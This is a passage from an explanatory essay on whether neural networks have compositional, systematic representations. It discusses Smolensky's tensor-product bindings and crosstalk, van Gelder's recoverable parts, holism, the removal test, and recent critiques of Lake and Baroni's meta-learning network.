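| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 3) | (2, 1), exactly John | (1, 3), exactly Mary |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (2.6, 0.8) and (2.8, 2.4) | (2.6, 2.8), John plus 0.6 of Mary | (0.64, 1.92), Mary at 64% strength |

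When the roles are at right angles, removing the lover leaves exactly "__ loves Mary", which is the result the test requires. If the roles overlap, reading the lover also picks up part of Mary, and removing the lover weakens Mary. Smolensky proves that for roles of equal length, the size of this intrusion, called crosstalk, is the cosine of the angle between them.

He also proves that crosstalk can be avoided if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In the second row, one can read the lover with (1, −0.75) instead of the lover's role vector, because (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the lover's role and 0 with the other. The result is (2.6 − 0.6, 2.8 − 1.8) = (2, 1), which is John. Subtracting John's binding then leaves Mary's undamaged. As with an oblique projection, this readout amplifies noise, here by a factor of 1.25.

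Tensor products can therefore pass the removal test, yet Fodor and McLaughlin denied that they have real constituents. In the overlapping case, John's numbers, 2 and 1, do not appear in the stored table. The same table could represent two other fillers, (2.6, 2.8) and (0.8, 2.4), in roles whose vectors are at right angles. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that only the activity of the units has effects and the bindings have no causal status of their own.

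Smolensky has the stronger argument here. If later layers read the table with (1, −0.75), then changing John's binding changes their output and changing Mary's does not, which is what causal work means in an ordinary experiment. But this doesn't explain why a network would develop roles and fillers in the first place. According to *Systematicity redux*, network theories face a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought theory. Smolensky wanted a theory in between, in which symbols describe the network's structures well but the processing satisfies many soft constraints at once.

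### How much crosstalk a system can tolerate

Suppose every pair of roles has the same cosine, ρ, and the fillers are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Reading a role then gives the right filler at strength 1 and the filler of every other role at strength ρ. If these other fillers are all different, their combined length is ρ times the square root of their number. If the same filler occupies several of the other roles, its strength is ρ times the number of those roles.

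| Cosine between roles | Different intruders needed to exceed the right filler in length | Other roles with the same filler needed for it to outscore the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 10,001 | 101 |

A system that picks the best-matching filler can tolerate many different intruding fillers, because each one scores only ρ. It fails much sooner when the same filler is repeated. At a cosine of 0.6, if John fills two other roles, the system will pick John where it should pick Mary.

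Overlap of this size may be rare in wide networks. Going by the token vectors that Liu and colleagues measured, two token vectors in a model with 4,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. At that cosine, one filler would have to occupy about 64 other roles. Cosines with mixed signs would partly cancel, which would raise this number. But nobody has shown that the roles in a language model are as spread out as its tokens, and related roles may overlap more.

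Small errors also compound. If a system recovers each part correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all of a 20-part structure right 82% of the time. At 95% per part the figure is 36%, and at 75% it is 0.3%. Lovering and Pavlick's pass mark of 75% is lenient even for three attributes, since all three would be right only 42% of the time. A network could therefore pass their test and still get almost every long combination wrong.

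Any network of fixed size has a limited capacity. If role vectors have m numbers, one can read at most m roles exactly. Beyond that, accuracy declines gradually, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider the limit a basic defect, because a classical computer can get more memory without a change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections. In Smolensky's scheme, though, binding and reading follow the same formulas at every size, so a larger network would use the same method. People also fail on long sentences, so a limit alone is not evidence against a network.

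### Parts that only need to be recoverable

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a composite doesn't need to contain its parts, as long as general and reliable processes can build it from those parts and recover them from it. One of his examples was Gödel numbering, a method from logic that encodes a formula as a single number.

A version for pictures could give ovals, rectangles and polygons the values 1, 2 and 3, and do the same for horizontal, vertical and ring-shaped layouts. The code for a picture is then

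2^shape × 3^layout

Suppose a single number encodes a figure's shape and layout as the product of two factors, so that a horizontal oval is 2 × 3 = 6, a horizontal rectangle is 4 × 3 = 12 and a vertical oval is 2 × 9 = 18. No linear method can separate the attributes, because deleting the only number deletes both. The removal test would therefore indicate entanglement. But dividing the code by 3 until it no longer divides evenly removes the layout and leaves 2 for every oval, 4 for every rectangle and 8 for every polygon. The same rule would work for a fourth shape that had never been encoded before.

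So productivity doesn't require parts that a linear edit can separate. Recoverable parts of some kind are harder to do without, because reasoning from a composite depends on them. A system that can recover all the parts can usually remove one by taking the composite apart and rebuilding it with that part's slot empty. Van Gelder's condition therefore supports a weaker removal test that allows any reliable method of deletion.

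In practice, linear separability may still matter, because codes like this one are fragile. With ten attributes of three values each, the largest code is about 2.7 × 10²⁹, but a 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven significant digits. A little noise would change the code for one picture into the code for another, so a network that has to cope with noise would benefit from storing the parts further apart.

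Fodor and McLaughlin's objection applies here too, since the number 18 contains no symbol for ovals until some process extracts one. The philosopher David Chalmers partly answered this objection in 1990 by training a network to turn compressed active sentences into passive ones without unpacking them first. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Eric Lormand accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but holds that their conclusion survives the counterexamples of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

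### Separable parts without productivity

NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, shows that a representation can have separable constituents and still be limited to a fixed length. As Smolensky describes it, the network reads seven letters at a time and has a separate pool of units for each position. Switching off one pool removes one letter and leaves the other six unchanged, so NETtalk's input passes the removal test. With 26 letters, it can represent about eight billion strings, but it can't represent a string of eight letters.

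Productivity requires that composites can be parts of larger composites. Smolensky allows for this by using a whole structure as the filler of another role, but the representation grows quickly with each level. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, one level of structure takes 1,000 numbers and two levels take 10,000.

Vegner and colleagues relate productivity to three levels of systematicity that Hadley proposed in 1994:

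- A weakly systematic system can handle familiar words in new combinations, provided that each word has already appeared in the same position.
- A quasi-systematic system can also do this inside embedded clauses.
- A strongly systematic system can handle words in positions where it has never met them.

They argue that weak systematicity gives no productivity, because a sentence longer than any in training must have at least one word in a new position. Strong systematicity gives full productivity. In the image experiment, shape and layout each keep the same role throughout, so even a perfect result would show at most weak systematicity.

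A network may also fail to use parts that it represents. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer had to recombine hidden variables. Researchers could decode the variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on new kinds of combination. It succeeded only with an added network that received the decoded variables directly.

### Holism

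Meaning holism is the view that what a concept means depends on its relations to many other concepts, perhaps all of them. Nobody can fully understand "bachelor" without understanding "male", or "red" without knowing that a surface can't be red and blue all over. A holist can say that the removal test applies the wrong standard, because if concepts depend on one another by nature, a model in which changing the country also changes the language is representing them properly. In a footnote, Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge the extensive debate about whether concepts should be entangled and say that they follow Fodor's assumptions.

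Holism concerns how concepts depend on one another across a whole system, whereas the removal test is applied to one representation at one moment. "Oval" may get its meaning from its links to "round", "shape" and "egg", but removing "vertical" from the activation vector for one picture leaves all of those links in the network's weights. A fully holistic network could therefore still pass the test. Editing the weights is closer to a test of holism, and holists would expect the finding that erasing "cat" from an image generator also makes its images of tigers worse.

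The objection succeeds where one concept includes another, so we shouldn't expect "bachelor" to survive the removal of "male". Fodor and Pylyshyn would agree, because they distinguish constituents from definitions. Even if every cup has a handle, the phrase "has a handle" is not part of the word "cup". Shape and layout are a fairer test, since either can vary without the other.

Fodor also had a reason to reject holism outright. If every link matters, two people with different beliefs never have exactly the same concept, which conflicts with his condition that people share concepts. Holists can reply that similar concepts are enough, but they must then answer the problem about turtles and Ferraris.

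### Composites with symbols of their own

Some composites clearly have their own entries in memory. Knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand "kick the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn note that the idiom also lacks the usual links to similar phrases, such as "kick over the bucket". Since people store idioms and remain productive, a network can have a separate symbol for "horizontal oval" and still be productive, as long as it can also use the parts.

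Having only composite symbols threatens the explanation of productive combination. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network with one basic feature for John as the lover of Mary, another for John as the hater of Sally, and so on. Such a network can distinguish these thoughts, but it needs roughly as many features as a language has sentences.

Testing a network on new combinations could show whether it has stored composites, usable parts or both, because it can't already have a symbol for a composite that wasn't in its training data. If removing layout stopped a network from recognising new composites but not familiar ones, the network would have both. Lovering and Pavlick's causal test could not show this, because they had trained their classifier on all 18 names.

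### Combinations that are not conjunctions

Fodor and Pylyshyn use "brown cow" as their model of how meanings combine. Something is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and a cow. They explain this with three facts: "brown" is a part of the phrase, putting an adjective before a noun often means "and", and "brown" has the same meaning in the phrase as it does alone.

"Fake gun" is an exception to the pattern because a fake gun is not a gun, and this makes the removal test ambiguous. If the test is about constituents, the representation of a fake gun should contain "gun" both before and after "fake" is removed. But if the "gun" probe has learned to detect real guns, its output should change from "no" to "yes" after the removal. A measure such as selectivity, which counts any change in that probe's output as damage, would then penalise a perfect removal.

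Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a milder case, the word "good". A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed, but they argue that "good" has the same meaning in both phrases. It means something like "answers to our interest in things of that kind", and the noun identifies the kind. That is why anyone can work out that a good flurg answers to the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is.

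On this account, removing "book" from "good book" should also remove the idea of being good to read and leave only a general "good". A researcher probing for "good to read" would find it damaged and might report entanglement, even though the network had combined the words correctly. For combinations like these, researchers need a theory of what each part contributes before they can say what should survive.

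### The systematicity debate in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent argument concerns a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described in *Nature* in 2023. They trained it on many small artificial languages, in which one word might mean a red disc and another "repeat three times". For each language, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret a new phrase, often with a colour word it had seen only on its own. This training is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Lake and Baroni concluded that the network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

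Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the examples from one of these languages and changed the phrase the network had to interpret. Of 100 random phrases, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. For one phrase, accuracy was 62% when the colour shown only on its own was green, and 16% when it was yellow. The network could learn words for repeating something two to eight times, the range used in its training, but not once or nine times. When the researchers trained a new version without words for repeating four times, it could not reliably learn one later.

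Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found similar problems. In 179 of 200 validation languages, the combination of operations had already occurred in training, so good scores on those languages could come from memory. On its worst language, the network answered 41% of the questions correctly and often treated the word for "twice" as meaning "three times".

Limited memory can't explain some of these errors, since yellow takes up no more room than green. They are good evidence that this network lacks a uniform rule for combining words. But it is a small network trained for one task, so its failures are weak evidence about large language models.

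The case for networks rests mainly on those larger models. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* has five authors, including Lake and Pavlick, who helped to design the removal test. It points out that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, already an old model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. People are not perfectly systematic either, and networks trained to imitate them reproduce their mistakes better than purely symbolic models do. The paper concludes that behaviour of this kind is no longer evidence that minds work by manipulating symbols, although symbols still describe the problems that minds have to solve. It adds that networks acquire these abilities from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code.

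Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the challenge was to explain why no mind understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn had already allowed that a network can behave systematically. In the example of the four-sentence language, an analysis into two names and a relation explains why every speaker should have exactly those four sentences, whereas a list produces perfect behaviour without explaining this.

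They are right about what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked. But the argument for symbols relied on the lack of another good explanation of how people behave, and it is weaker if networks without built-in symbols come to behave the same way. A full defense of networks would have to show what in their training or design makes gaps unlikely, and meta-learning is so far only a candidate.

Vegner and colleagues write that a network with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The removal test could help researchers find one. The network would have to handle new combinations reliably, including nested ones, and have constituents that no method can separate. A failure under INLP or LEACE would not be enough to show this, since van Gelder's kind of code would also fail and still have parts that a nonlinear process could recover.
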